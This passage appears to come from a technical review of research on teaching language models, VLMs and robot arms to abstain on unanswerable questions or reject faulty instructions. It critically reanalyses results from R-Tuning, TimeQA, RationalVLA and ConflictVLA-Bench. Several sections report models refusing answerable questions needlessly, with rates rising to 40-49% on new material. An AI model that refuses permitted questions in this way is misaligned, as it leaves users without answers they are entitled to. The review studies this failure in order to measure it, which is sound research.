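The remaining questions are harder to explain this way. To reach a recall of 94.7%, the gate must have rejected at least 60 of the 68 questions about absent objects. It may have compared the question with the frames or responded to Claude's phrasing. A text classifier like the one Wu and colleagues used would help distinguish these possibilities, but SpaceReject has no such baseline.

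The gate trained only on altered videos is better evidence, despite its lower score. Nearly every question in its training data appears with both labels, so it could not have learned which label to choose from the wording. The test videos contain no traces of erasing, which it could have learned to detect in training, yet it still abstained on 64% of the unanswerable questions and 19% of the answerable ones. It most likely learned something about the mismatch between a question and the scene that carried over to new places.

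It is uncertain whether abstention also carried over to a new type of question. Erasing objects creates no examples of properties that a camera cannot record. If the gate rejected all 68 questions about absent objects, it would have needed to reject only 18 of the other 67 (27%) to reach its total, which is not far above its false-alarm rate.

The paper also gives conflicting accounts of how the unanswerable questions were checked. According to the main text, three robotics specialists checked each question against the video and kept it only if all three agreed. The appendix instead describes one author checking each question against captions and a sample of frames, which could miss an object visible only briefly.

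### Text models that learn what they do not know

Research on text models has tested transfer more directly. *R-Tuning* (Zhang, Diao and colleagues, 2023) makes the strongest claim for it, calling refusal a "meta-skill" that is not tied to any one task.

Their method has a language model answer every training question from memory, then fine-tunes it to give the correct answer followed by "I am sure" for questions it got right, and "I am unsure" for questions it got wrong. The labels therefore depend on what the model knows. Unlike in AbstainEQA, the two classes of question do not come from different authors, so the model cannot use differences in the authors' styles to predict the label.

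Zhang and colleagues trained models on five datasets and tested them on a sixth, HaluEval. They measured average precision, which is high when a model is more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones. R-Tuning did better than ordinary fine-tuning on HaluEval, which is their main evidence for a meta-skill. In six narrower tests, they trained models on one dataset and tested them on unfamiliar topics from the same dataset. R-Tuning did better in four of these and worse in two. The only two clear improvements, of 13 and 10 points, came from the largest model, which has 13 billion parameters.

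The models also refused unanswerable questions, although all their training questions had answers. Some of these new questions contradict common sense, such as why mice can catch cats, and others ask about invented things, such as the lifespan of a creature called the Leogoteo. Models trained with R-Tuning refused 87% to 99% of the questions in three such collections, compared with 1% to 35% for models trained with ordinary fine-tuning.

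However, all three collections contained only unanswerable questions. One of them, SelfAware, originally included 2,337 answerable questions, which would have shown how often the models refused needlessly, but the researchers left them out.

The results for a second version of R-Tuning give some idea of the false-alarm rate. This version replaces the answer with a refusal, much as fine-tuning on AbstainEQA does. The researchers used ParaRel, a dataset of facts grouped by relation, such as where someone was born or what field they worked in. They trained on 15 relations and kept 16 others for testing. The shares below are calculated from how many questions each fine-tuned model answered and how many of those the original model got right.

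| Model | Relations | Refused, where the original model was wrong | Refused, where the original model was right | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | Trained | 80% | 12% | 2.0 |
| 3B | New | 69% | 37% | 0.8 |
| 7B | Trained | 80% | 16% | 1.9 |
| 7B | New | 84% | 49% | 1.0 |
| 13B | Trained | 84% | 17% | 1.9 |
| 13B | New | 86% | 40% | 1.3 |

On new relations, the two larger models still refused most of the questions that the original models got wrong, with almost the same recall as on the trained relations. But they also refused 40% to 49% of the questions that the original models got right, two to three times the rate on the trained relations, and their ability to discriminate between the two groups fell by a third to a half. A test with only unanswerable questions would not have shown this drop.

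Part of what transferred was a tendency to refuse, but these figures don't rule out a meta-skill. A d′ of 1.0 to 1.3 on new relations is well above zero, and it was highest in the largest model. Fine-tuning also changes what a model can answer, so the original model's success is only an approximate measure of what the fine-tuned one knows.

R-Tuning teaches a model about the limits of its memory, but an embodied agent must judge the evidence in front of it. *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (2025) applies R-Tuning to models that answer using retrieved documents, which is closer to the embodied case because the evidence is supplied with the question.

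### Beyond SQuAD 2.0

The best-known dataset for judging evidence in this way is SQuAD 2.0, in which a model reads a paragraph and either uses it to answer a question or abstains. Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang (2018), in *Know What You Don't Know*, had crowdworkers write over 50,000 unanswerable questions meant to look answerable. A strong system that scored 86% on the earlier version, where every question had an answer, scored only 66% on the new one.

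That effort did not remove every shortcut. According to *Answerability in Retrieval-Augmented Open-Domain Question Answering* (2024), Yatskar found in 2019 that the unanswerable questions were generally easy to detect. Many were what he called "entity salads", or had false premises, topic errors or missing information.

Sulem, Hay and Roth (2021), in *Do We Know What We Don't Know?*, compiled new questions about short texts to test how a system trained on SQuAD 2.0 would do outside that dataset. For example, given the sentence "John was born in New York", the question "Who was born in New York?" has an answer, but "Who was born in France?" does not. Nothing in the second question marks it as unanswerable, so a system has to compare it with the sentence, just as an agent has to compare a question with a room.

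Sulem and colleagues report that a top system performed considerably worse on questions from outside its training domain. This is evidence against easy transfer, even from a large dataset designed to prevent shortcuts. But overall performance could have fallen because the system answered questions it should have refused, refused ones it should have answered, or picked the wrong words from the text.

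### Training on questions about time

Zhou, Jin and colleagues (2026) report the separate counts in a more recent study, *When Silence Is Golden*. They trained language models on TimeQA, a set of questions about facts that change over time. One question is who Anna Karina's spouse was from 1966 to 1967. GPT-4o named a husband, although the question has no correct answer. The models receive a long document with each question and should reply "No Answer" when the document does not settle it.

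The researchers fine-tuned two Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, then tested them without further training on SQuAD 2.0, using a test with 1,531 unanswerable questions. The "easy" half of TimeQA has explicit dates, while the "hard" half has vaguer expressions such as "early 1980s".

| Model | Training | Correct abstentions | Recall | Needless abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | None | 1,266 | 82.7% | 1,047 |
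| 1.5B | SFT, easy | 1,052 | 68.7% | 665 |
| 1.5B | SFT, hard | 889 | 58.1% | 578 |
| 1.5B | Reinforcement learning, easy | 11 | 0.7% | 4 |
| 7B | None | 193 | 12.6% | 19 |
| 7B | SFT, easy | 1,062 | 69.4% | 330 |
| 7B | SFT, hard | 1,031 | 67.3% | 359 |

After SFT on the easy questions, the 7B model consistently made more correct abstentions, but the 1.5B model made 214 fewer on SQuAD. This contradicts Zhou and colleagues' claim that both models improved consistently. The models' recall differed by 70 points before fine-tuning and by less than a point afterwards. Fine-tuning on the same data seems to have brought them to a similar level of caution by making the 7B model refuse more often and the 1.5B model less often.

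The 7B model's recall on unanswerable questions rose from 13% to 69%, but its needless abstentions also rose, from 19 to 330, so the gain may not all be transfer. The model's d′, which measures how well it distinguishes unanswerable questions from answerable ones, depends on how many answerable questions the test contained. There were at least 1,047, because the untuned 1.5B model refused that many of them. If there were exactly 1,047, greater caution alone would have raised the 7B model's recall to about 68%, which is almost the whole gain. If there were 3,000, caution alone would have raised it to about 55%, and the other 14 points would reflect better discrimination.

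Abstention transferred much less to HellaSwag and MMLU, two multiple-choice tests. After SFT on the easy questions, the 7B model abstained on 33 of 240 unanswerable questions in HellaSwag, up from 7, but its needless abstentions rose from 44 to 134. On MMLU it abstained correctly 42 times, up from 17. SQuAD's similarity to TimeQA probably helped transfer, since both supply a text that may or may not contain the answer.

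Reinforcement learning had a more extreme effect. The researchers first fine-tuned the 1.5B model on worked examples of reasoning, then trained it by rewarding its replies. A correct "No Answer" earned 1 point and a correct answer up to 2, while abstaining needlessly or answering an unanswerable question earned none. Using the right format earned a small bonus. On the easy half of TimeQA, the model then recognised more unanswerable questions than it had after SFT alone. On SQuAD, however, it correctly abstained on only 11 of 1,531 unanswerable questions, compared with 1,266 before any training.

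The mix of training questions also mattered. When only 12.4% of the easy questions were unanswerable, the model rarely abstained, but when the researchers raised the share to 50%, it abstained on everything. The rewards make both outcomes likely for a model that cannot yet tell answerable questions from unanswerable ones. Let $\pi$ be the share of unanswerable questions and $r$ the average reward for attempting an answerable one. Ignoring the format bonus, the average reward per question is $(1-\pi)r$ for always answering and $\pi$ for always abstaining. At 12.4%, always answering gives the higher reward as soon as $r$ exceeds 0.14. At 50%, $r$ would have to exceed 1, which is half of the maximum reward.

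### From documents to rooms

The text results are relevant to embodied agents mainly because SFT minimises the same loss whether the evidence is a paragraph or a video. SQuAD and TimeQA also resemble the episodic-memory form of EQA, with a document in place of a recording. If text models can raise their recall on new questions mostly by refusing more often, researchers should check for the same effect in robots before they claim transfer.

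We cannot use text results to predict how well learned abstention will transfer in a robot. A text model receives all its evidence in words, whereas a robot can also misperceive the scene. If the robot moves or is moved, the missing evidence may come into view. Questions that require opening a cupboard have no close counterpart in a fixed paragraph. Training might transfer worse under these conditions. It might also transfer better, because a scene contains many signs of missing evidence that a text does not, such as a closed door or an obstructed view.

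The text models here are also small, with at most 13 billion parameters, and the R-Tuning results suggest that larger models discriminate better on new material. A larger VLM might carry over more of what it learns. Testing this would take a leave-one-type-out experiment with paired scenes for each question of the held-out type, to distinguish transfer from extra caution.

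## Does a robot trained to refuse also stop acting?

A text model that declines a question has nothing further to do. A robot can reply that it sees no orange block and still pick up the red one, and a test that scores only replies would count this as a correct refusal. A robot can also leave an impossible task unfinished without having declined it, for instance because it reached for the wrong object and dropped it. A test that checks only whether the task was completed would count this as a refusal too.

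The planners in RoboAbstention only described what they would do, and the robots in SpaceReject only returned a location. To find out whether training to refuse also affects movement, researchers have to watch what the robot does after it gets an instruction it should decline.

### Training an arm to reject instructions

*Do What?* (Hsieh, Hsieh et al., 2025) fine-tuned a VLA to reject instructions that mention objects missing from the scene. The base model, LLARVA, receives a camera image, an instruction and the arm's recent joint positions, and generates the next movement token by token. It can generate sentences the same way, so the usual cross-entropy loss can train it to produce both.

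The training data came from 800 simulated episodes for each task. About 20% of the episodes had an absurd instruction, such as "open the top elephant". In roughly another 65%, the instruction in a tenth of the steps named a plausible object that was not in the scene. For example, if the instruction is to close the blue safe but the scene has only a jar, the target reply is "I don't see a safe in the current scene. Do you mean jar?"

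The test used the same nine tasks with the objects in random positions. The table averages the published results over the tasks.

| Measure | LLARVA, valid instructions only | Fine-tuned on false instructions too |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible but absent objects detected | 0% | 100% |
| Absurd instructions detected | 0% | 95.6% |
| Valid tasks completed | 38.7% | 42.7% |

LLARVA scored zero on detection because its training contained no refusals, so almost any model that sometimes refuses would beat it. The size of the gain is also uncertain, because Hsieh and colleagues report a 97.56% improvement in detection in the abstract of their August 2025 preprint but 58.89% in the abstract of the conference version.

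The fine-tuned model did no worse than LLARVA on valid tasks overall, completing 96 of 225 trials to LLARVA's 87, a difference well within chance. However, there is no separate false-alarm rate, so some of the 129 valid trials that the fine-tuned model failed could have been needless refusals. Such refusals must be rare on the two easiest tasks, sliding a block and sweeping dirt into a dustpan, where it succeeded in 92% and 88% of trials. It never succeeded at closing a jar, but its overall score for that task was 50% because it rejected every false instruction.

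Every false instruction that Hsieh and colleagues quote can be recognised from its wording alone. A text-only model could learn from the valid instructions that "open" goes with "drawer" and "close" with "jar", then reject any other combination. It could even offer the right correction, since the jar is the object that usually gets closed. A better test would be to ask the robot to close the jar in a scene that has only a drawer.

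The test program read the model's reply first and ran the predicted movements only if the model had accepted the instruction. This check kept the arm still after a refusal, so the arm's stillness doesn't show whether the model would have generated harmless movements. That question matters for any robot that lacks such a check.

### A token that stops the arm

In *RationalVLA*, Song, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared several ways of training a robot to reject instructions. They created RAMA, a set of 14,412 defective instructions for CALVIN, a simulated desk with objects that a robot arm can move. A program made most of them by replacing part of a valid instruction. For example, it changed "go push the blue block" to "go push the orange block" in a scene with no orange block. Other replacements produced impossible shapes, sizes, objects or motions. GPT-4o wrote the unsafe and irrelevant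 instructions.

Their own model, RationalVLA, has two parts. The first, a VLM, reads the instruction and the image, then generates either "Sure" and an action token or "Sorry" and a rejection token. The second, 3D Diffuser Actor, uses the action token's internal representation to produce movement. If the VLM generates a rejection token, 3D Diffuser Actor receives a list of zeros instead, which stops it. This design ties refusing to stopping, so fine-tuning only has to teach the VLM which token to choose. The fine-tuning data were 70% ordinary CALVIN examples and 30% RAMA.

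Song and colleagues trained the systems in three CALVIN environments and tested them in a fourth, using 159 defective instructions that were not in the training set. Each run began with a defective instruction and continued with five valid tasks in unfamiliar wording. They scored how many valid tasks the robot then completed in a row, not the refusal itself. A robot that moved during the defective instruction therefore lost no points if it disturbed nothing important.

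The table compares success on the first valid task with and without a defective instruction before it.

| System | No defective instruction | After a defective instruction |
|---|---|---|
| 3D Diffuser Actor, fine-tuned to stay still | 65.2% | 43.7% |
| RoboFlamingo, fine-tuned to output no action | 62.0% | 46.0% |
| 3D Diffuser Actor with GPT-4o as a filter | 65.2% | 64.3% |
| RationalVLA | 80.9% | 74.3% |

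RoboFlamingo is the most direct test of whether supervised fine-tuning can make a VLA stop, because nothing in its design forces it to stay still after a refusal. In one failure shown by Song and colleagues, the fine-tuned robot received an instruction about an orange block that did not exist, then picked up the red block and put it in a cabinet. The next instruction was to lift the red block from the table, which was no longer possible, and the robot kept trying until its time ran out.

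That is only one chosen example, and the 16-point drop has more than one possible cause. The figure without a defective instruction seems to come from a version of RoboFlamingo trained only on valid tasks. Fine-tuning on RAMA might have left the robot moving when it should have stayed still, or made it stay still after valid instructions too. The published scores don't show which happened, for either RoboFlamingo or 3D Diffuser Actor.

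Performance on later tasks dropped least with the GPT-4o filter, which had a prompt but no training on RAMA. The drop was less than one point, even though Song and colleagues assumed that the filter would let every valid instruction through when there were no defective ones. RationalVLA completed more tasks mainly because it handled unfamiliar wording better. It led the system with the GPT-4o filter by 0.96 tasks per run after a defective instruction and by 1.06 without one, so better refusal does not explain any of the lead.

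Learning to reject instructions did not noticeably worsen RationalVLA's performance on valid tasks. With familiar wording and no defective instructions, it completed 95.7% of first tasks, compared with 93.8% for 3D Diffuser Actor alone. It therefore needlessly refused at most 4.3% of those first instructions, and at most 19.1% when the wording was unfamiliar.

A model could probably solve much of RAMA from the text alone. The four CALVIN environments differ in textures and object positions, so if none of them has an orange block, the word "orange" is enough to reject an instruction. RationalVLA also did best on irrelevant commands, which anyone could reject without seeing the desk.

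A small test on a real robot is harder to explain this way. The robot lifted a watermelon, one of its ordinary tasks, in 90% of 20 trials when the watermelon was there. Song and colleagues also told it to lift the watermelon when there was none, then to put a pepper in a bowl. It succeeded 80% of the time, compared with 75% when it only had to move the pepper. A robot that rejected any mention of a watermelon would have failed the ordinary task. The tests with and without the watermelon are not exactly comparable, because the ordinary test used odd paraphrases such as "Elevate the Citrullus lanatus specimen". Also, if the score depended only on the pepper, a trial would have counted as a success even if the robot had first grabbed harmlessly at the empty table.

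### Searching before giving up

A robot arm can usually see the whole table, but a robot that moves through a house has to search before it can tell whether an object is there. *VLN-NF* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests this with instructions to find an object in a particular room. The robot can move, stop and identify the object, or declare NOT-FOUND. For each valid instruction, a language model wrote a counterpart that replaces the target with a plausible but absent object, such as a plate instead of a cup. An object detector then checked every view of the room for the replacement object. The main test has 718 pairs of instructions from ten buildings not in the training set.

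A robot that declares NOT-FOUND at the doorway is right whenever the object is absent, which is half the time. But it would give the same answer if the object were behind the counter. A premature NOT-FOUND is therefore a surface refusal pattern in the robot's actions, because the robot decides without checking the part of the room that would settle the question.

Su and colleagues designed a score, REV-SPL, that gives little credit for this. In a simplified but equivalent form, it is

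$$\text{REV-SPL} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} S^r_i \, S^d_i \, C_i \, E_i, \qquad E_i = \text{the smaller of } \frac{p_i}{\ell_i} \text{ and } \frac{\ell_i}{p_i}$$

For each of the $N$ instructions, $S^r_i$ is 1 if the robot reaches the right room and $S^d_i$ is 1 if its final decision is correct; each is 0 otherwise. $C_i$ is the share of the room's objects that came into view, $p_i$ is the distance the robot travelled while searching the room, and $\ell_i$ is the length of a reference search. The factor $E_i$ is 1 when the search is as long as the reference and falls when it is shorter or longer.

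Suppose the reference search is 10 metres long. A robot that correctly declares NOT-FOUND after 2 metres, having seen 40% of the objects, scores 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08. If it instead declares NOT-FOUND after 12.5 metres, having seen 90%, it scores 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72.

The table shows four of the six systems. The last column is the share of runs with both the right room and the right decision, divided by the share that reached the room.

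| System | Reached the room | Room and decision both right | REV-SPL | Right decision, once in the room |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DUET, supervised | 53.8% | 33.8% | 4.2% | 63% |
| MapGPT, prompted | 30.0% | 14.0% | 3.2% | 47% |
| ROAM with GPT-3.5 | 58.6% | 37.6% | 6.1% | 64% |
| ROAM with GPT-4o | 62.6% | 41.4% | 5.6% | 66% |

Su and colleagues added a NOT-FOUND option to DUET, an existing navigation model, and trained it to imitate the reference searches. They argue that this kind of training encourages robots to give up early, because many different searches are reasonable and the examples don't mark when a search is complete. Their own system, ROAM, uses a trained model to get to the room and a prompted language model to search it.

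Once in the room, ROAM with GPT-3.5 and DUET made the right decision about equally often, in just under two-thirds of cases, so ROAM's lead in REV-SPL does not mean that it makes much better decisions. A robot that always gave the same answer would be right in about half. ROAM got both the room and the decision right in 37.6% of runs, but its REV-SPL is far lower, mostly because its searches were much longer or shorter than the reference.

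The wording gives fewer clues here than in RAMA or Hsieh and colleagues' data, because the two instructions in a pair differ only in the object. A text-only model could still learn which objects the language model tends to choose as replacements. The main results include neither such a model nor separate figures for recall and false alarms.

Su and colleagues examined why ROAM sometimes declared NOT-FOUND when the object was there. In 55.7% of these errors, it had never reached the right room. In those cases, it should have neither answered the question nor declared the object absent. A more accurate reply would be that it had been unable to search the room, so the user would know the object might still be there.

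### Failing without stopping

*ConflictVLA-Bench* (Hou, Wu and Chang, 2026) examines the movements themselves. The benchmark has 1,413 invalid tasks for LIBERO, a simulator of household tasks for a robot arm. Each is given with and without an added prompt to check for problems, making 2,826 in total. An instruction may contradict itself, mention an absent object, assume a false spatial relation or require something physically impossible. Tasks have one or more steps and one or more faults.

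For each invalid task, the same robot also performs the original valid task from the same starting position. If it completes the valid task but not the invalid one, lack of skill at the original task is an unlikely explanation. Hou and colleagues then compare the two runs in three ways:

- Target approach is how much closer the gripper gets to the original target, as a share of how much closer it gets in the valid run. If it closes 30 cm in the valid run and 21 cm in the invalid one, the score is 70%.
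- Trajectory similarity is $e^{-\bar{d}/10}$, where $\bar{d}$ is the average distance in centimetres between the two paths after an alignment that allows for differences in speed. An average gap of 5 cm gives 61%.
- Action suppression is how much smaller the robot's movements are than in the valid run. It is 0% if they are at least as large and 100% if the robot does not move.

They tested the published LIBERO versions of eight VLAs from five starting positions per task, for 14,530 runs per model. The results below are for the standard prompt. The last three columns cover only runs where the robot completed the valid task but failed the matching invalid one. Similarity is measured over the first 20 actions.

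| Model | Valid tasks completed | Original goal completed despite the fault | Target approach | Early similarity | Action suppression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 78.7% | 22.5% | 68.7% | 76.1% | 37.0% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 98.3% | 71.1% | 64.0% | 69.4% | 19.3% |
| $\pi_0$ | 93.1% | 57.6% | 68.8% | 74.0% | 13.3% |
| $\pi_0$-FAST | 83.4% | 44.8% | 74.1% | 84.5% | 17.8% |
| $\pi_{0.5}$ | 94.5% | 77.2% | 58.6% | 65.3% | 19.2% |
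| GR00T N1.7 | 92.1% | 63.2% | 67.7% | 75.0% | 19.9% |
| VLA-JEPA | 99.0% | 69.1% | 67.4% | 73.4% | 32.0% |
| UniVLA | 84.1% | 59.5% | 70.2% | 80.6% | 20.1% |

Six of the eight models completed the original goal in more than half of the invalid tasks. When an instruction contradicted itself, $\pi_{0.5}$ completed the original goal 93.8% of the time, compared with 95.0% for the matching valid tasks. It could have detected the contradiction from the instruction alone.

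When OpenVLA failed a task, its gripper still covered more than two-thirds of the usual approach to the target, and its movements were only 37% smaller. Hou and colleagues call this pattern Failed Persistence. Counting only completed tasks makes OpenVLA look the most cautious, because its success rate fell from 78.7% to 22.5%. Results vary widely from run to run, so the pattern does not describe every failure, but in about a quarter of each model's failures the gripper covered roughly 90% or more of the usual approach.

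Early similarity is the weakest of these measures because both runs start from the same position, so their paths can't differ much at first. If the gripper moves steadily 10 cm away during the first 20 actions of the valid run, a robot that stays still would score about 60% or more. Hou and colleagues do not report a score for a motionless robot. A motionless robot would score zero on target approach, but that measure can also overstate persistence, because starting on the earlier steps of a task is not necessarily a mistake if only the last step is impossible.

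Hou and colleagues also added a prompt that told the models to check the instruction and not to act if it was faulty. No model improved on all the movement measures. $\pi_0$-FAST's rate of completing the original goal fell by 20.8 percentage points on invalid tasks, but by 38.8 points on valid ones. OpenVLA's fell by 5.4 and 20.2 points. The prompt seems to have disrupted these two models in general, whereas similar prompts made RoboAbstention's planners refuse most faulty instructions in words.

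None of the eight models is described as trained to refuse, so the benchmark shows how ordinary VLAs respond to false instructions, but not whether training to refuse would stop them from acting on those instructions. Researchers could run the fine-tuned RoboFlamingo through the same kind of matched test to see whether it stays still, heads for the wrong block, or stops moving for valid tasks too.

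### When the robot ignores the instruction

A robot can't notice a fault in an instruction it ignores. In the *LangForce* tabletop experiment described earlier, the VLA trained without instructions scored only about three points lower than the one trained with them.

*LangForce* explains the result with a limit on how much an instruction can affect what a robot does:

$$I(\ell; a \mid v) \le H(\ell \mid v)$$

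The left side is the information that the instruction $\ell$ and the action $a$ share once the scene $v$ is known. The right side is how uncertain the instruction is given the scene. If every kitchen with an open drawer in the training data comes with an instruction to close it, that uncertainty is zero, and the instruction adds no information about the action beyond what the scene already provides.

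The same shortcut exists in LIBERO, on which ConflictVLA-Bench is based. In three of its four subsets, each scene has only one task, and a model trained without instructions completed 90.2%, 99.6% and 86.0% of trials. In the fourth subset, Goal, the same objects appear with several tasks, such as putting a bowl in a drawer or on a stove. The model completed only 9.8% of trials there, compared with 97.4% for a model trained with instructions.

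This could explain why so many robots in ConflictVLA-Bench completed the original goal after a false instruction. They may have recognised the scene and carried out its usual task. The evidence is indirect, because the model trained without instructions had to use this shortcut, while the eight VLAs were also given instructions. Results for each LIBERO subset would help, because robots relying on the scene should complete the original goal much less often in the Goal subset. Hou and colleagues break the results down only by type of fault.

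A test of refusal has to rule out both shortcuts. RAMA, VLN-NF and ConflictVLA-Bench change the instruction and keep the scene, which exposes a robot that ignores the instruction but not one that relies on its wording. The same-question pairs described earlier do the opposite. Two instructions and two scenes can do both:

| Instruction | Only a jar on the table | Only a safe on the table |
|---|---|---|
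| "Close the jar" | Closes the jar | Declines and stays still |
| "Close the safe" | Declines and stays still | Closes the safe |

A robot that decides whether to act or decline from the instruction alone, or from the scene alone, gets exactly two of the four cases right. To get all four right, it has to compare the instruction with the scene. Checking the arm's movements as well as the reply would show whether a robot that declines to close the safe still reaches for the jar.

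## Is the recognition already in the model, and can other training bring it out?

After fine-tuning on AbstainEQA, the 7B model abstained on far more of the unanswerable questions and only a few more of the answerable ones. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) could have done this in two ways. It may have taught the model a new rule for refusing, such as abstaining when a question begins with "who". Or the untuned model may already have detected the problem with a question, such as three paintings fitting the description, without this affecting its reply. SFT would then have linked the detection to the reply. This second explanation is called an elicitation hypothesis because training would draw out an existing ability instead of building one.

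There are hints that models without abstention training recognise some unanswerable questions but answer them anyway. As noted earlier, a prompt alone made Claude Sonnet 4.5 abstain on most of AbstainEQA's unanswerable questions, and Claude Opus often wrote that it had never seen the object it was asked about, then gave an answer.

The d′ values rule out greater caution as an explanation for the 7B model's gain, but they don't rule out wording. Researchers would have to look at the untuned model's internal states to find out whether it also had information about the scene that it wasn't using.

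### Reading answerability from internal states

As a model processes its input, each layer produces a long list of numbers for every token. A linear probe is a simple classifier that predicts some property of the input from such a list, $x$:

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot x + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

This is the same logistic regression as in the TF-IDF classifier, but its inputs are the model's internal states instead of word counts. Researchers fit the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ to labelled examples without changing the model.

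Suppose the list has only two numbers, and the probe has learned $w = (1.5, -1)$ and $b = -1$. If "What does the painting depict?" produces the state (2.0, 0.5) in a room with three paintings, the score is 1.5 and the probability that the question is unanswerable is 82%. If the same question produces (0.2, 0.5) in a room with one painting, the probability is 23%. The model could still give the same reply in both rooms.

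Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, trained probes on five text models that write out their reasoning before they answer. The models worked on maths problems. An earlier team had made some of these unanswerable by deleting or blurring key information, adding unrealistic conditions or unrelated objects, or removing the question. One problem is to evaluate an expression containing the symbol ⊗, which is never defined.

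Liu and colleagues trained a probe for each layer on 2,000 pairs of answerable and unanswerable problems, using 1,000 tokens from the model's reasoning on each problem. They used another 200 pairs to choose the best layer. To classify a new problem, they averaged the probe's predictions over all the tokens so far. Accuracy rose steadily during the reasoning and ended above 80% for most models.

The models showed much less of this in their replies. The prompt told them to reply "I don't know" if a problem lacked information, but they did so on 17% to 54% of the unanswerable problems in the test set. In three of the models, about two-thirds of the attempts without that reply ran out of tokens, sometimes after the model had written that information might be missing, and the rest ended in an invented answer.

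Liu and colleagues then inserted a prompt into the model's reasoning when the probe's prediction passed a threshold. The prompt warned that the question might lack information and told the model to stop and reply "I don't know" if its reasoning relied on anything undefined or missing. They also let the model finish early. The test had 284 problems of each kind.

| Model | Unanswerable problems on which it abstained | Answerable problems solved |
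|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 16.9% → 60.9% | 62.0% → 60.9% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 21.1% → 73.9% | 69.7% → 67.3% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 37.0% → 74.3% | 70.4% → 68.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 47.2% → 75.3% | 60.9% → 61.6% |
| Qwen3-14B | 54.2% → 78.2% | 66.6% → 65.0% |

The probe seems to add to the prompt's effect. Liu and colleagues also tried interrupting the model to ask for an immediate answer, and inserting the prompt only if it replied "I don't know". R1-Distill-Qwen-7B then abstained on 41.6% of the unanswerable problems, compared with 73.9% when the probe was the trigger. It solved about as many answerable problems with either trigger. The probe therefore picked out many unanswerable problems that the model's interim answers missed.

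The results are weaker evidence that the model's own recognition caused the abstentions. Liu and colleagues inserted a written warning rather than changing the model's internal state, so the model may have found the flaw only after the warning prompted it to look. Their main comparisons also lack a version that inserts the warning into every problem. The accuracy figures can also hide needless refusals, because R1-Distill-Llama-8B failed 38% of the answerable problems before the intervention, and refusing any of those instead would not have lowered its accuracy.

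### Is the probe picking up wording?

A model's internal states encode the words of its input, so a probe can learn the same verbal cues as a text classifier. This is a serious concern for the maths problems, because their unanswerable versions come from editing the text. Even a reader who can't do the maths can notice that a problem's question is missing.

The probe's accuracy rises during reasoning, which is some evidence that it detects more than the wording of the problem, since that wording is there from the start. However, if the model writes that "the problem lacks sufficient information" in its reasoning, the probe can pick up that phrase. The phrase would be a sign of recognition, but anyone could see it without a probe.

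Several controls would help:

- Train a TF-IDF classifier on the same problems, and another on the model's written reasoning. The probe's accuracy is evidence of hidden recognition only to the extent that it exceeds theirs.
- Train the probe on some kinds of edit and test it on another. A probe that depends on the marks of one kind of edit should then do badly.
- Change the internal state along the probe's direction $w$ and see whether the model's replies change. A probe can find information that has no effect on the replies.

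Liu and colleagues' main experiments include none of these. In a maths problem, the evidence and the question are also in the same text, so it is hard to change one without the other. With an embodied agent this is easy, and the same-question pairs described earlier would show whether a probe depends only on wording.

Researchers could train a probe on the untuned model and test it on such pairs, then fine-tune the model and check its replies on the same pairs.

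| Does the untuned model's probe separate the scenes? | Does the fine-tuned model abstain only where it should? | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Fine-tuning connected abstention to information the model already had |
| Yes | No | The information was there, but fine-tuning taught a different rule |
| No | Yes | Fine-tuning built the recognition, or the probe missed it |
| No | No | The model may not perceive the relevant detail |

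The gate in *Semantic Flip* resembles a probe because it classifies the internal states of a frozen VLM, but it also lacks a question-only control.

A probe could pass the paired test even if the model doesn't recognise that the question is unanswerable. The model might represent only that there are three paintings, and the probe might have learned from its training labels to classify "three" as "unanswerable". One way to check is to train the probe on ambiguous references and test it on hidden objects. If it still works, the model probably represents something more general than the number of paintings.

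### Choosing what to train on

If a model already distinguishes what it can and can't answer, SFT should work better when the training targets follow that distinction. *Purging the Gray Zone* (An, Lou and colleagues, 2026) tested a version of this idea with text models that answer trivia questions from memory.

They first had the model answer 10,000 questions and trained a probe to predict, from the state at the last token of the question, whether the answer would be right. For every other training question, they computed the distance from the probe's boundary:

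$$d(x) = \frac{w \cdot x + b}{\lVert w \rVert}$$

A large positive value means the probe confidently predicts that the model will answer correctly, a large negative value means it confidently predicts a wrong answer, and a value near zero means it is uncertain. Ordinary SFT on only the 25% of questions with values farthest from zero then taught the model to answer the positive ones and reply "I don't know" to the negative ones.

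An and colleagues compared this with R-Tuning, which labels questions by whether the model answered correctly. Across four datasets, their method scored 2.7 to 5.3 points higher than R-Tuning with Llama3-8B and 0.5 to 2.9 points higher with Qwen3-8B, on a reliability score that combines the F1 for answering and the F1 for abstaining. The gain seems to come from discarding the uncertain questions, because when SFT used the probe's labels but kept those questions, it beat R-Tuning in only four of the eight comparisons.

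These gains fit the elicitation hypothesis, but a simpler explanation is that they come from removing bad labels, which helps most kinds of training. Questions near the boundary often have unreliable labels because the model may have guessed right or made a formatting mistake. The main results also include no text classifier to show how much of the probe's signal comes from the wording of the questions. An unfamiliar name may be enough to predict that a model won't know the answer. Such a name is partly a legitimate cue for questions about memory, but the wording of a question about a monitor can't show whether its brand is visible.

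Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, instead asked which examples in an ordinary SFT dataset affect abstention. They used influence functions, which estimate how a trained model would change if one training example counted slightly more. For an example $z$, the influence score is

$$\mathcal{I}_f(z) = -\nabla f^{\top} H^{-1} \nabla \mathcal{L}(z)$$

Here $f$ measures the probability the model assigns to abstaining replies to 300 unanswerable questions, and $\nabla f$ is the direction of parameter change that raises $f$ fastest. The gradient $\nabla \mathcal{L}(z)$ is the direction that raises the loss on $z$ fastest, and $H$ describes how the training loss curves around the current parameters. A positive score predicts that giving $z$ more weight will make abstention more likely.

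One high-scoring example pairs a request for the social security number of Alice from Wonderland with a refusal. One low-scoring example pairs a question about whether two pieces of music are similar "or not something you know" with a confident comparison.

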